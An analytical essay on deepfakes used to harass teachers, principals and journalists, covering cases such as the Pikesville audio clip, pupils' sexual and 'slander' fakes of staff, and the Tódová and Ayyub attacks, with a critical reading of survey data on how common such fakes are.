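The voice in the clip addressed someone called Kathy, and the public decided that this was Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. In June 2026 she filed a second suit, against Darien, the district and several of its current and former employees, The Banner reported. She says that strangers threatened her and demanded her resignation, that searches for her name still bring up the clip first, and that she is now afraid to have her voice recorded. The clip attributed no words to her, but someone who wants to frame a principal will usually name other people to make the scene convincing, and those people can be blamed too.

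### Carmel, 2023

A year before Pikesville, three pupils at Carmel High School, north of New York City, posted fake videos on TikTok of John Piscitella, the principal of a nearby middle school. In one, a male voice over footage of Piscitella ranted against Black pupils for 37 seconds, according to Best Life, citing the Washington Post. He seemed to say that he was bringing a machine gun to school. Another video imitated a member of the sheriff's office and threatened to hang people.

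The district learned of the videos on 12 February 2023. Three days later it announced that they were fakes, that pupils had made them with AI, and that it was dealing with those pupils under its code of conduct, according to VICE News. Piscitella therefore did not spend months under suspicion as Eiswert did. The videos were also much less believable than the Eiswert recording, because a principal is far more likely to complain about test scores in private than to announce a massacre on TikTok.

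Parents were angry with the district, whose statement condemned the racism in the videos at length but left out the threats to shoot Black children. Many parents learned of the threats only when they watched the videos on 2 March, after their children had spent two more weeks in school, according to News 12's *'We're not happy.' Carmel parents furious they were not informed over threats* (2023). Some planned to sue.

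The district had established that the threats came from real pupils at a neighbouring school and not from the principal, so the parents had good reason to expect a warning. The sheriff considered the videos neither criminal nor a hate crime, according to Mahoning Matters' *Racist, ominous video of principal was really student-made deepfake, NY school says*. A captain in the sheriff's office told Kushner that the pupils "had no idea where it was going to go".

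### Cases since Pikesville

Later cases in which the target is named involve teachers more often than principals. Cheryl Bennett, a teacher in England's West Midlands, went into hiding after a doctored clip appeared to show her using a racist slur. The clip drew millions of views, and by January 2025 she had won substantial damages, according to The Guardian's *Teacher was 'forced into hiding' after fake video* (2025). The clip may have been a cheapfake, doctored without AI, but Bennett faced the same accusation as Eiswert.

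In 2025, a video of a teacher circulated among pupils in Orrington, Maine. The superintendent, James Stoneton, told parents that it was an AI fake and defended the teacher, according to WABI's *AOS 47 teacher target of deepfake video, Orrington superintendent says* (2025).

An interviewee in EdTech Magazine (2026) described a more routine version, in which pupils photograph staff and use AI to make them appear to do something inappropriate, and schools then open investigations and suspend people. This is one person's account, without figures, so it does not establish how often this happens. Schools do seem badly prepared for it. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported survey data in November indicating that many educators are not well versed in the risk of deepfakes.

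### Why schools are easy to use against their own staff

In September 2026 an elementary school principal in Tomball, Texas, left a voicemail for the parents of a five-year-old girl who had reported that another pupil touched her inappropriately. The principal apparently thought she had hung up, and the voicemail recorded her laughing about the family and saying that her "sympathetic voice kinda goes away" when parents are crazy. The district put her on leave while it investigated, according to *Principal Put On Leave After Calling Parents 'Crazy' In Voicemail* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026).

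That recording was genuine, and the district's first step was paid leave, as it was for Eiswert in Baltimore County. If the Pikesville clip had been real, keeping Eiswert in charge would have left several hundred Black pupils under a principal who despised them. A few months of paid leave for one adult seems a smaller harm, and an official who has to decide within hours will nearly always choose it.

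But the leave itself does harm. People who hear that the district has removed a principal tend to assume that it has found something, even when it hasn't yet. Eiswert also lost access to his school email and his colleagues, according to his suit, just when he needed people to vouch for him. The person who sends the fake therefore does not have to inflict the penalty, because the school does so in good faith by following its own safeguarding rules.

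Clearing an accused school leader takes far longer than suspending one. Eiswert's union, the Council of Administrative and Supervisory Employees, hired AI experts and arranged a polygraph test, which he passed. But polygraphs are weak evidence, and some people will doubt experts hired by the accused person's union. The police could compel phone and email companies to hand over records, which a school cannot do, but they still needed more than three months.

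Adam Blaylock, a lawyer for school districts in Michigan, told Banerji (2024), in *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats*, that a district risks an expensive lawsuit if it ends a principal's career over a fake recording. But if the district neither fires nor demotes the principal, the principal will struggle to prove damages in court. Principals are also likelier targets than most employees because they discipline pupils, disappoint parents and investigate staff, any of whom may want revenge.

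Baltimore County could probably have handled the case better. A school district can put a principal on leave without condemning him. In January the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, publicly called the comments "disturbing" and "highly offensive", which suited a finding better than an open question. Johnny Olszewski, who headed the county government, says he condemned the words but also stressed the need to establish whether the recording was real, which seems a better response.

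Accusing someone too soon can be expensive as well as unfair. In a case elsewhere in Maryland that did not involve AI, a jury awarded $500,000 to Dan Engler, an English teacher whom a school-wide email had accused of racism, according to Fox News.

It is harder to judge whether the district should have announced earlier that the clip was fake. The union had given it evidence, but the police had not finished investigating, and an announcement might have warned the suspect. Rogers appeared beside the police chief in April when the chief called the recording fake. Stoneton's quick defence of the Orrington teacher looks admirable because the video was fake. A superintendent who gives the same assurance about a genuine recording sides with an abuser against the children, and will have trouble getting anyone to report later abuse.

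### Genuine recordings that nobody was meant to make

Schools cannot solve the problem by ignoring anonymous or secret recordings, because some abuse comes to light only that way. Kushner recounts how a mother in Australia exposed an abusive teacher by sewing a small recorder into her five-year-old's scrunchie. Without the recording, it would have been the child's word against the teacher's, and a young child makes a poor witness against an adult. The first people to hear the Pikesville clip had good reason to think it was a similar recording.

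In 2023 the conservative activist James O'Keefe told a school board meeting in New Jersey that he would give families free cameras to catch "corruption, lies and abuse" at their schools. The board responded by banning covert recording on campus. Teachers can reasonably object to constant secret surveillance, which also supplies audio for voice clones. But a ban stops parents from making real recordings and does almost nothing to prevent deepfakes, because someone with a voice-cloning subscription can work from a voicemail greeting.

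A better safeguard might be to ask for the original file and, in confidence, the name of the person who made it. Nobody came forward to say they had recorded the rant attributed to Eiswert, and that should have raised some doubt. It wouldn't have proved the clip was fake, since a secretary who records her boss has good reasons to stay anonymous. Any rule strict enough to have stopped the Pikesville clip on the first day would also have stopped some genuine recordings.

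### Does Darien fit the description?

Darien's case clearly meets the four tests for upward harassment. Eiswert could reprimand him, investigate him and decline to renew his contract, while Darien had no such power over Eiswert. Darien's lawyer told the court that colleagues constantly reprimanded and yelled at him and that he felt "belittled and powerless". He may well have felt that way, but investigating the payment was part of Eiswert's job.

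He fits the label of low-accountability actor much less well, because Eiswert was investigating him at the time over $1,916 and several broken procedures. Police believed he made the clip in retaliation for that inquiry. The fake was therefore an attempt to escape accountability by someone already subject to it, which complicates the claim that deepfakes shift power to anonymous outsiders.

His job at the school also helped police catch him. The clip was convincing because it mentioned staff names and private grievances that only an insider could have known, and Eiswert named him to detectives on the first day. A stranger with no recorded dispute would have been harder to find.

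Darien's four-month sentence was light, and his lawyer said he could not have foreseen criminal charges at all. It was still a heavier punishment than any the Carmel pupils are known to have received. Their school identified them within days, but they avoided prosecution and had little to fear from being caught. Darien got part of what he seems to have wanted when Eiswert left Pikesville for good, but he submitted his own resignation that spring, while the district was recommending his dismissal.

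## Sexual and mocking fakes of teachers

Many of the fakes that pupils make of teachers can do harm even if nobody believes them, unlike the Pikesville recording, which harmed Eric Eiswert because people believed it. Cook reported in June 2026 that some New Zealand teachers were too traumatised to work after pupils made pornographic deepfakes of them. Two principals had told Patrick Walsh, the Auckland headmaster, about such images, and he had discussed the problem with at least five or six principals in the previous six months.

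### Why a fake can hurt without fooling anyone

A fake nude picture can humiliate a teacher even when her pupils know it is fake, because humiliation depends mostly on what other people have seen and are talking about. The pupils have still seen a naked body with her face on it, and she has to keep teaching them knowing this. *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 American teachers about sexual deepfakes in schools. One teacher, imagining a pupil as the victim, described "feeling like everybody has seen you naked" even though the body in the picture isn't yours.

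A fake can also damage a teacher's authority. She can give detentions, but a lesson runs only if most pupils do as she asks without being threatened with one. It is harder to tell off a boy who may have the picture on his phone, and harder still when every pupil knows the others have seen it, because one smirk can remind the whole class of it.

Fakes can also frighten teachers when nobody believes they are real, including teachers who haven't been targeted. Sean Lyons of Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, told Cook that teachers worry about what might already be out there, and that some victims avoid work and social events because of what people who have seen the fake might say. In England, pupils put Thomas Michael, a deputy safeguarding lead at a West Midlands school, into a mocking video on an anonymous TikTok account. He said that not knowing who was responsible made staff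 wary of what they said and whom they talked to, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*.

A sexual deepfake can humiliate a teacher even when everyone knows it is fake, just as an insult can humiliate someone without being true. In a survey by Thorn, a child-protection charity, 9% of young people said deepfakes cause no harm, mainly because the images aren't real and don't physically hurt anyone, Education Week (2025) reported. They have a point about privacy, since a leaked genuine photograph exposes something that a fabricated one cannot, but a sexual deepfake is closer to an insult than to a leak.

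Survey evidence on this question is weaker than it looks. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) found that 83% of American high school pupils and 72% of teachers thought sharing a sexual deepfake was as damaging to the person shown as sharing a real image. Most of these respondents were guessing how somebody else would feel. The survey also defined deepfakes as "incredibly realistic", so respondents may have pictured a fake that people would believe. Walsh's examples are more direct evidence because some of the images distressed the teachers without fooling anyone, although his account is second-hand.

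Proving that an image is false can do little to help the person targeted, as a case from about 2014 shows. Combi (2026), in *How AI deepfakes are humiliating teachers and pupils in British schools*, describes a friend in her first teaching job whose pupils were passing round a pornographic film and claiming that she was the woman in it. The film was unaltered, and the actress merely looked like her. The deputy head and the chair of governors came to her door on a Saturday morning and made her watch some of it. She proved that she was not the woman in the film, and the school apologised and supported her, but she resigned anyway. Her case shows that the humiliation can continue after people stop believing the claim, but not that a fake nobody believes does as much harm, since some people had believed the story at first.

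### A cartoon, a labelled parody and a nude

A fake can harm a teacher even if nobody believes it is real, but whether it does depends on what it shows. If pupils make a cartoon of her as a dragon setting fire to late homework, nobody takes it for a photograph, and it does her almost no harm. An equally crude cartoon that showed her naked could humiliate her badly.

The second fake is a lip-synced video with "AI parody" written across it, in which the teacher seems to announce that homework now matters more than sleep. The label removes most of the risk that a parent will complain to the school, at least until somebody reposts the clip without it. The label protects her less if she seems to confess to hitting pupils, because some viewers will know she never said it and still wonder why her pupils chose that joke.

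The third is a realistic nude. Labelling it as fake makes very little difference, because the humiliation comes from the picture and from people having seen it. Realism still matters, since a school governor or a parent may take an unlabelled version for a real photograph. To clear herself, the teacher may then have to discuss her body with her employer.

The argument therefore holds well for sexual fakes, partly for accusations, and hardly at all for mild mockery. All three do more harm when people believe them, and a teacher whose school believes the fake has to deal with the school as well as the fake itself.

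### What happened to the teachers

Combi describes two English teachers whose pupils put them into pornographic deepfakes. She changed both their names. Casey, 29, who teaches at a private school in the West Country, came back from the summer break to find that a pupil had inserted her into a video with a well-known porn performer. Two governors, who did not seem to understand AI, treated her as though she had made the film. She spent her own time and money proving it was fake. The boys responsible got a three-day suspension, the school's usual punishment for vaping, and nobody apologised to her. She is now thinking of leaving teaching.

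Hannah, 27, teaches in London. Pupils circulated explicit deepfakes of her around the school. Its managers called the police and permanently expelled a Year 11 pupil. With her agreement, the school then held assemblies about online ethics and the law. Combi does not give either school's side, and two cases are too few to show how English schools usually react. But they suggest that a school can add to the harm by doubting the teacher, even when the pupils who made the fake are known.

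PPTA, a New Zealand teachers' union, says its members know this outcome from older forms of abuse. In PPTA's *Submission On the Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), its Women's Committee described "upskirting", or secretly photographing or filming under a teacher's or pupil's skirt. The committee says the person harmed almost always ends up leaving the school, even when the school has punished the offender or brought the two sides together. It gives no figures and was arguing for a new law, so "almost always" may be too strong, but Casey's position and the resignation of Combi's friend fit the pattern.

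A school can often keep two pupils apart by changing a timetable, but keeping a pupil apart from their teacher is much harder. *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) reports that Jeff Wardle, a high school principal in Illinois, holds "reentry meetings" in which a suspended pupil and the person they hurt talk before sharing a classroom again. Wardle described these as meetings between pupils. A teacher could attend one too, but she would have to tell a boy who had made pornography of her how it had felt, and then mark his work.

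In Texas, a pupil allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a teacher and posted them online, according to 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non-consensual deepfakes, report shows*. In South Korea in 2024, users of the messaging app Telegram swapped sexual deepfakes in groups devoted to particular schools. Teachers were among the victims, though most of the attention went to the girls in the pictures.

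### What the surveys count

Several organisations have tried to measure how common these fakes are in schools. In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked teachers whether, in the 2023–24 school year, they had "heard about incident(s) of deepfakes being shared" that showed people associated with their school. The group ran another poll a year later and published it in *Hand in Hand*. Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers in England, asked in 2026 about sexual images that pupils had made with AI. Education Week (2024) reported a survey in which its research centre asked about worries as well as experience.

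| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues, June–August 2024 | 1,316 US pupils in grades 9–12; 1,006 teachers of grades 6–12 | Hearing of deepfakes of people associated with the school, 2023–24 | Any deepfake: 40% of pupils, 29% of teachers. Sexual: 15% of pupils, 11% of teachers |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, June–August 2025 | 1,030 US pupils in grades 9–12; 806 teachers of grades 6–12 | Deepfakes at the school, 2024–25 | Any deepfake: 36% of pupils. Sexual: 21% of teachers |
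| Teacher Tapp, 2026, in Schools Week | Teachers in England; number not published | Pupils making sexual AI images of other pupils, and targeting staff | Secondary: 23% (pupils), 12% (staff). Primary: 3% (pupils), 2% (staff) |
| EdWeek Research Center, September 2024, in Education Week | Over 1,100 US teachers, principals and district leaders | Concern that pupils would make deepfakes of peers or educators | More than half somewhat or very concerned |

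Only the last survey in the table measures worry. The others mostly measure what people have heard, which is easy to mistake for how often deepfakes occur. Laird and colleagues make something like this mistake when they multiply their percentages by the 15.32 million pupils in American public high schools and conclude that millions of pupils "have experiences with" deepfakes, including 2.3 million with sexual ones. These figures estimate how many pupils had heard of a deepfake, and only a small fraction of those pupils can have appeared in one.

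The share of teachers who know of a case can be much larger than the share who are victims. For example, a group of 100 secondary schools with 60 teachers each has 6,000 teachers. If pupils at 12 of the schools each time target one teacher with a sexual deepfake, and the whole staff hears about it, then 720 teachers, or 12%, know of a case. That matches the Teacher Tapp figure for staff, but only 12 teachers, or 0.2%, are victims. If only half the staff at each affected school hear about it, the same 12% means 24 schools and 24 victims. Schools where the picture never comes to light do not add to the 12%.

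The percentage who know of a case is therefore a rough minimum for the share of schools that have had one, provided the rumours are true. It is a poor guide to a particular teacher's risk. In the 2024 American poll, Laird and colleagues found that 43% of the teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake said it showed a teacher, administrator or other member of staff. But only 11% of teachers had heard of one, so those who said it showed staff made up about 5% of all the teachers polled, or fewer than 50 people.

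Between the two American polls, the share of pupils who reported any deepfake fell from 40% to 36%, according to K-12 Dive, a small drop that may be noise. Over the same year, the share of teachers who reported sexual deepfakes at their school nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. That rise is too big to be sampling error. Pupils probably made more sexual fakes, and schools probably also found out about more of them, since deepfakes were in the news that year and more victims may have come forward.

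None of the 17 teachers whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2024 knew of a case at their own school. This is compatible with the poll from the same summer, in which 11% of teachers knew of a case. At that rate, the chance that 17 teachers picked at random would all know of none is about 14% (0.89^17). At the 2025 rate of 21%, the chance would be about 2%, so the same result from new interviews would be surprising.

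The 17 interviewees were not a random sample. Twelve came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and five came through the researchers' own contacts. The researchers did not look for teachers who had dealt with a case, and they say their study cannot measure how common such cases are. Several interviewees suspected that cases were happening out of sight. One reasoned that pupils clever enough to make these images were clever enough to hide them. Many educators in the EdWeek survey that Banerji reported in November 2026 knew little about the risk of deepfakes, which is another reason to think that teachers miss some cases.

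### Pupils and teachers compared

Pupils are victims more often than teachers. Walsh told Cook that he heard about deepfakes of other pupils much more often than deepfakes of teachers, and that boys often made them. In England, 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil who had made a sexual image of another pupil, about twice the share who said that pupils had targeted staff. Reporters at WIRED and Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted nearly 90 schools and 600 pupils worldwide affected by deepfake nudes, according to WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought*.

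But schools have far more pupils than teachers, so the risks to an individual pupil and an individual teacher may be closer than these numbers suggest. Say the 100 imaginary schools have 960 pupils each, or 16 per teacher, and 23 of the schools have had a case involving pupils. At about seven victims per school, the average from the WIRED count, 161 of the 96,000 pupils would be victims, or 0.17%, compared with 0.2% of teachers. This calculation is very rough, and cases that reach the news probably involve more victims than most. With only two victims per case, the pupils' rate would fall to about 0.05%, roughly a quarter of the teachers' rate.

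Teachers and pupils could face the same risk of being deepfaked and still be harmed differently. Combi interviewed Charlotte, a 15-year-old in foster care whose classmates put her into an extremely violent pornographic video. The boys got three-day suspensions, and the school discouraged her from taking legal action. She then had to go back to class with them while everyone laughed at her. A teacher in that position can ask her union for help or eventually resign. Both are hard, but a 15-year-old can't do either. Unlike Charlotte, though, the teacher has to keep order among the boys who made the video.

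### Satire and harassment

Some fakes of teachers are not sexual. In the United States, pupils use face-swapping and lip-sync tools to make AI videos mocking school staff, which they post on "slander pages" on TikTok and Instagram, according to Landymore, in *Teens Are Using AI to Create "Slander" Videos of Their Teachers*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. One video put a teacher's face on a person twitching in a bathroom, with a caption about fentanyl. Another, which got more than 107,000 likes, showed the superintendent of a Texas school district singing a love song with Benjamin Netanyahu and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The anonymous pupil who posted it has also called a teacher a "predator". He told WIRED that his videos were satirical.

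There are good reasons to leave such pages alone. Pupils have to attend school and can't vote out the people who run it, so ridicule is one of the few ways they can answer back. They mocked teachers long before they had AI. Nobody thinks that a Texas superintendent really sang with Epstein, and American judges protected a cruder MySpace profile of a principal partly because nobody had taken it seriously. Schools are also bad judges of jokes about themselves. The superintendent's district promised discipline and "possible legal consequences" for content that was "misleading or disruptive to the learning environment". A harmless joke that made a class laugh could count as disruptive, and so could the cartoon of the dragon.

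The strongest argument against these videos is that they can reach a large audience of strangers. Classmates know the maths teacher in a video and can tell that it is a joke, but a stranger who sees the word "predator" cannot. The pupil with the Texas account said that he didn't want anyone to stalk the people in his videos or publish their addresses, but also that he wanted to make the page "as big as possible". The bigger it gets, the less he can control what his followers do. Most classroom teachers never chose public life, and they cannot answer an anonymous account.

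The account at Thomas Michael's school shows how this can become a campaign. Pupils sent in requests for videos, he said, and the owner shut the account down whenever teachers found it, then reopened it under another name. Some of the videos were antisemitic, and some accused teachers of misconduct. The video of Michael made a slightly cruel joke about his love life, showing him at a wedding, throwing a bunch of flowers that no woman caught. Its caption also suggested that he was talking to Year 12 girls, who are 16 or 17, an accusation that could end a teacher's career.

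Whether a fake of a teacher is satire or harassment depends much more on what it shows and what its maker does with it than on the maker's intentions or the word "satire". Mocking how teachers do their jobs, dress or talk is satire even when it is unkind, and a pupil who posts one such video has probably not harassed anybody. A fake becomes harassment when it is sexual, when it makes an accusation that a stranger could believe, or when the same people keep targeting a teacher after it is clear that they are hurting that teacher. Sexual fakes are harassment even with a disclaimer, because the disclaimer does nothing about the harm and a pupil could make any point about teaching without a sexual fake.

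By this standard the superintendent's duet is satire, though in poor taste, because it mocks an official who runs a whole district and it is too absurd to believe. The fentanyl video is harder to classify. One such post looks like a nasty joke, but a series of them about the same teacher would be harassment. The "predator" video is harassment, and so is the caption about Year 12 girls, unless the accusation is true.

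That exception matters because pupils sometimes know about a dangerous teacher before any adult does, and an anonymous post can be their first attempt to tell someone. A deepfake is a bad way to do it, because once the school has shown that the video is false, even a guilty teacher can cite it as proof that pupils make things up, and the next pupil who complains will find it harder to be taken seriously.

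## Deepfakes of journalists

Unlike a teacher mocked by pupils, a journalist cannot discipline the people who mock her. But her audience trusts her on things it cannot check. A viewer who has never met a newsreader may move his savings the same afternoon if she reports that a bank has failed.

Someone can use a deepfake to exploit the public's trust in a journalist by making her appear to say something false, or to damage that trust by making her look corrupt or ridiculous. Only the second use is clearly meant as an attack on her, but statistics on deepfakes of journalists usually count both.

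### What the counts include

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) divides deepfakes of journalists into three uses: fraud, manipulation of public opinion and harassment. RSF says fraud is the most common. Manipulation means either using a familiar face to make false news credible or discrediting a journalist with invented statements. Harassment aims to humiliate the journalist, and it gives people who already dislike them something to rally around.

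Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that at least 100 journalists in 27 countries had their likenesses used in deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. Seventy-four of them were women, according to RSF's February 2026 newsletter. RSF counted cases that had come to light, without trying to be exhaustive, and calls them the visible part of a much larger problem.

The count therefore can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many journalists there are in those countries and searching equally hard for fakes of each of them. Known cases will tend to overrepresent television presenters, whose viewers notice and complain, compared with local reporters, whom few people would recognise. The share of women is also hard to interpret. If half the journalists with well-known faces are women, 74 out of 100 means that a woman's risk is nearly three times a man's, but the gap would be smaller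 if women's cases were more likely to become public.

Europe's Mapping Media Freedom database, which records attacks on journalists, gives a better idea of how many cases are harassment. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* analyses 58 incidents from 2022 to 2026 in which someone used AI to obstruct or intimidate journalists. Seventeen were scams and 16 were Russian disinformation, some of which copied whole news websites rather than a particular person. Five were sexual deepfakes and five were political attacks on individual journalists. These groups cover 43 of the 58 incidents. The sexual and political attacks come closest to upward harassment and make up about a sixth of the total.

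The true share of sexual fakes is probably higher. Free Press Unlimited easily found websites carrying explicit deepfakes of 13 Dutch women, three of them journalists, while the database had only five sexual cases from all of Europe in about four years. Many such fakes must therefore go unreported, perhaps because the women don't know about them or don't want to draw attention to them.

### Fraud and propaganda with a familiar face

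Karen Davila, a television news presenter in the Philippines, said in a May 2026 UN Women article that she had seen deepfakes of herself selling questionable health products and finance schemes. Others showed her walking out of the studio or fighting with politicians, scenes that get people to click on a page.

The people behind the pages use the fakes to gain followers. Davila expects them to delete the evidence before the 2028 elections and present each page as a politician's legitimate account. Nobody can check that prediction yet, but if she is right, some of what looks like ordinary fraud is preparation for an election campaign.

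An AI-generated advertisement made Gabriel Mellqvist, a Swedish financial journalist, seem to endorse a fraudulent investment platform. According to Free Press Unlimited, about 500 people lost roughly 46 million euros, an average of more than 90,000 euros each. The fraud relied on people's respect for Mellqvist, who is frustrated by the damage to his reputation.

Propagandists also rely on journalists' credibility. According to RSF, a Facebook video in September 2025 used the face and voice of Pedro Benevides, a Portuguese presenter, to accuse his country's government of plotting with drug companies during the pandemic. His presence was meant to make the accusation believable. The video can also harm Benevides, because a viewer who learns that the claim is false but not that the video is fake may conclude that he lied.

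In 2024, a deepfake showed Julien Fanciulli, a presenter on the French channel France 24, announcing that President Macron had postponed a trip to Kyiv because of a planned assassination. The video appeared on pravda.fr, part of a pro-Russian network of at least 193 websites.

Davila has hired lawyers and sent many letters to get fakes taken down, but new ones have appeared. She could understandably call that harassment, though a fraudster would stop using her face if another presenter's earned more. Benevides and Fanciulli were also replaceable, but Monika Tódová was much less so.

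### Monika Tódová and the invented conversation

Tódová is a reporter at the Slovak newspaper *Denník N*. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a recording appeared of a conversation that never took place, in which she seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia. Šimečka seemed to describe buying votes in Roma villages, and the two voices also mentioned money for Tódová, according to the International Press Institute (IPI).

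Tódová had reported for years on corruption around Robert Fico, who went on to win the election, so the recording implicated her in the kind of wrongdoing she was known for exposing. She later said it sounded like her voice. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) describes the recording as the first reported audio deepfake of a journalist in the European Union.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the recording spread. Someone created the video file, which showed subtitled still photographs of the two, after 10 a.m. that day. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha". Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45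 p.m. and reported shortly before 10 p.m. that it was fake. In all, more than 100,000 people may have seen it.

Six hours is fast for a fact-check, and much faster than any response at Pikesville. But the recording came out during the legal silence period before the vote, when Slovak media may not discuss election news. Marček's post was still online in November. Other pro-Russian figures shared the clip. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that one of them wrote that Šimečka and Tódová were finished and that "The police will be coming for you soon".

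Several newspapers wondered whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) give good reasons to doubt this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and often refused to talk to them, so the polls that showed him behind before he won may have been wrong. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half already believed stories about rigged elections. The clip probably confirmed what many listeners already thought. That makes it less important to the result, but it still accused Tódová of a crime in front of an audience ready to believe it.

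Tódová filed a criminal complaint. The police first decided the recording was not persuasive enough to investigate, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. A prosecutor disagreed and ordered a second investigation, in which the police questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was. They did not question Harabin. In October 2024 the police gave up because they could not trace the recording's maker. Tódová complained again, and the prosecutor ordered a third investigation.

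It is unclear how much the maker cared about Tódová herself, since Šimečka was the one running for office. IPI suggests that the clip could both discredit a journalist and support the Russian government's story that the United States was manipulating the election. Tódová was the most attacked journalist in Slovakia in the months before the vote, so she was probably not picked at random.

### Rana Ayyub

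Rana Ayyub is an investigative journalist in Mumbai. In April 2018, after she criticised India's ruling party, the BJP, someone told her on WhatsApp that something very disturbing was on its way and asked her not to react. She then received a pornographic video with her face in it. She told The World (2019) that she froze and could not watch more than three or four frames, and that she felt she was "out there in public domain naked".

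She could tell the video was fake because the woman in it did not have her curly hair, but she thought an ordinary viewer would believe it. It spread across social media, and strangers contacted her offering to pay for sex. Other people published her personal details online. The stress put her in hospital. Like the sexual deepfakes of teachers, the video would have humiliated her even if no one had believed it, though some people evidently did.

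Ayyub wrote an article that year headed "I Was The Victim Of A Deepfake Porn Plot Intended To Silence Me". It remains unclear who was behind the plot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 769* attributes the video only to unnamed "deepfake creators". The case for blaming supporters of the ruling party rests on the timing and on what else was happening to her. PEN America's *Rana Ayyub* reports that social media accounts were falsely claiming in 2018 that she had defended child rapists and hated all Indians. The circumstantial case is strong, though the evidence that party supporters spread the video is stronger than the evidence that they made it.

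### The UN Women survey

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 641 women in public life in 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists and human rights defenders, who were surveyed for UN Women between August and November 2025. Nearly 24% of those who answered a question about AI said the online abuse they had experienced involved it. Among journalists, the figure was 19%.

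Fewer had experienced deepfakes. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the second report from the survey, found that 6% of the women had experienced "deepfakes or manipulated images/video". Among the 353 journalists, the figure was 4.5%, or about 16 women. The question covered cheapfakes as well as deepfakes, but UN News' *Abuse of women journalists made 'easier and more damaging' by AI* described the 6% as victims of AI-generated images. The 6% could still be too low, because a woman may not know that someone has put her face into a video on a pornographic website.

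Self-censorship was far more common. Of all the women, 41% said online violence had led them to censor themselves on social media, and 19% said it had led them to do so at work. Among journalists, the figures were 45% and 22%. The researchers modelled the survey on one of women journalists, conducted in 2020 and published by UNESCO, so some answers can be compared.

| Women journalists who reported | 2020 | 2025 |
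|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 73% | 75% |
| Offline abuse that they connected with online violence | 20% | 42% |
| Censoring themselves on social media | 30% | 45% |
| Reporting online violence to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Taking legal action | 8% | 14% |

All but the first of these increases would be too big to be chance if the samples were random, but neither was. UN Women, UNESCO and their partners sent the survey to their own networks, and recipients passed it on. Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer 50 questions about it. Posetti and colleagues accept that the results do not generalise to all women in these jobs. They also invited people from the 2020 survey to take part again, and those whose situation had got worse may have been keener to return.

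However, this kind of selection does not easily explain the whole change. If the 2025 survey had attracted more victims, the share who had experienced online violence should also have risen, but it stayed almost the same. The severity of the abuse, its consequences or the political climate around it probably did get worse for the women who answered.

Of all the women who reported online violence to the police, 10% said that it had led to charges, and 24% said that officers had treated them in a way that felt like victim-blaming.

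### Do deepfakes silence journalists?

An attack silences a journalist when the harm it has done or might do to her leads her to drop, soften or never start work she would otherwise have published. This is self-censorship when the decision is her own. Staying off social media can be a result of silencing, but it may also be just a sensible way to avoid unpleasant people, so the 22% who censor themselves at work are better evidence of silencing than the 45% who do so online.

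Posetti and Williams (2026), in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis*, write that "The chilling effect is verified." This is reasonable for online violence in general, subject to the caveat about the sample, because the women themselves gave that violence as their reason. The survey does not verify the effect for deepfakes, because the question was about women's reactions to online violence of every kind.

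Judging by the survey's numbers, deepfakes seem to explain only a small part of the rise in self-censorship. Of the 351 women journalists who answered the question about self-censorship in 2025, about 159 had censored themselves on social media, 54 more than the roughly 105 expected at the 2020 rate. Only about 16 women journalists had experienced a deepfake or other manipulated image. Even if all 16 censored themselves solely because of the fake, 38 of the extra 54 would need another explanation.

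Fear of deepfakes could be part of that explanation. Francesca Donner, who founded the news publication *The Persistent*, told UN Women that journalists now wonder before writing some kinds of story whether it will get them attacked. What happened to Ayyub could deter a reporter who has never been the target of a deepfake herself. But abuse without any fake can have the same effect. The clearest account of silencing in the survey comes from an Indian environmental journalist, who did not mention a deepfake. She described withdrawing from investigative reporting after thousands of WhatsApp messages called her a traitor and local activists confronted her relatives. Davila received tens of thousands of abusive comments an hour from bots after she moderated a presidential debate in 2016, well before generative AI.

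Comparing what journalists publish before and after an attack would give better evidence. Researchers could pair each journalist targeted by a deepfake with a colleague who covered the same subject and received about as much ordinary abuse, then count how many stories each wrote about that subject in the following year. Matching the abuse matters because deepfakes often arrive together with threats and published addresses, as Ayyub's did. If the deepfaked journalists gave up the subject more often, the deepfakes probably had an effect beyond that of the other abuse.

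Even a breakdown of the answers to the UN Women survey could not settle this, because a self-censorship rate of 45% among 16 women would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Comparing published work would miss stories that frightened reporters never proposed, so researchers would also need to interview reporters and their editors.

The video's effect on Ayyub is hard to judge from what its maker intended. She went on to write a column for the *Washington Post*, and in March 2022 officials stopped her at Mumbai airport on her way to give a speech about Indian democracy, according to PEN America. However, readers cannot tell from her published work what she decided to leave out.

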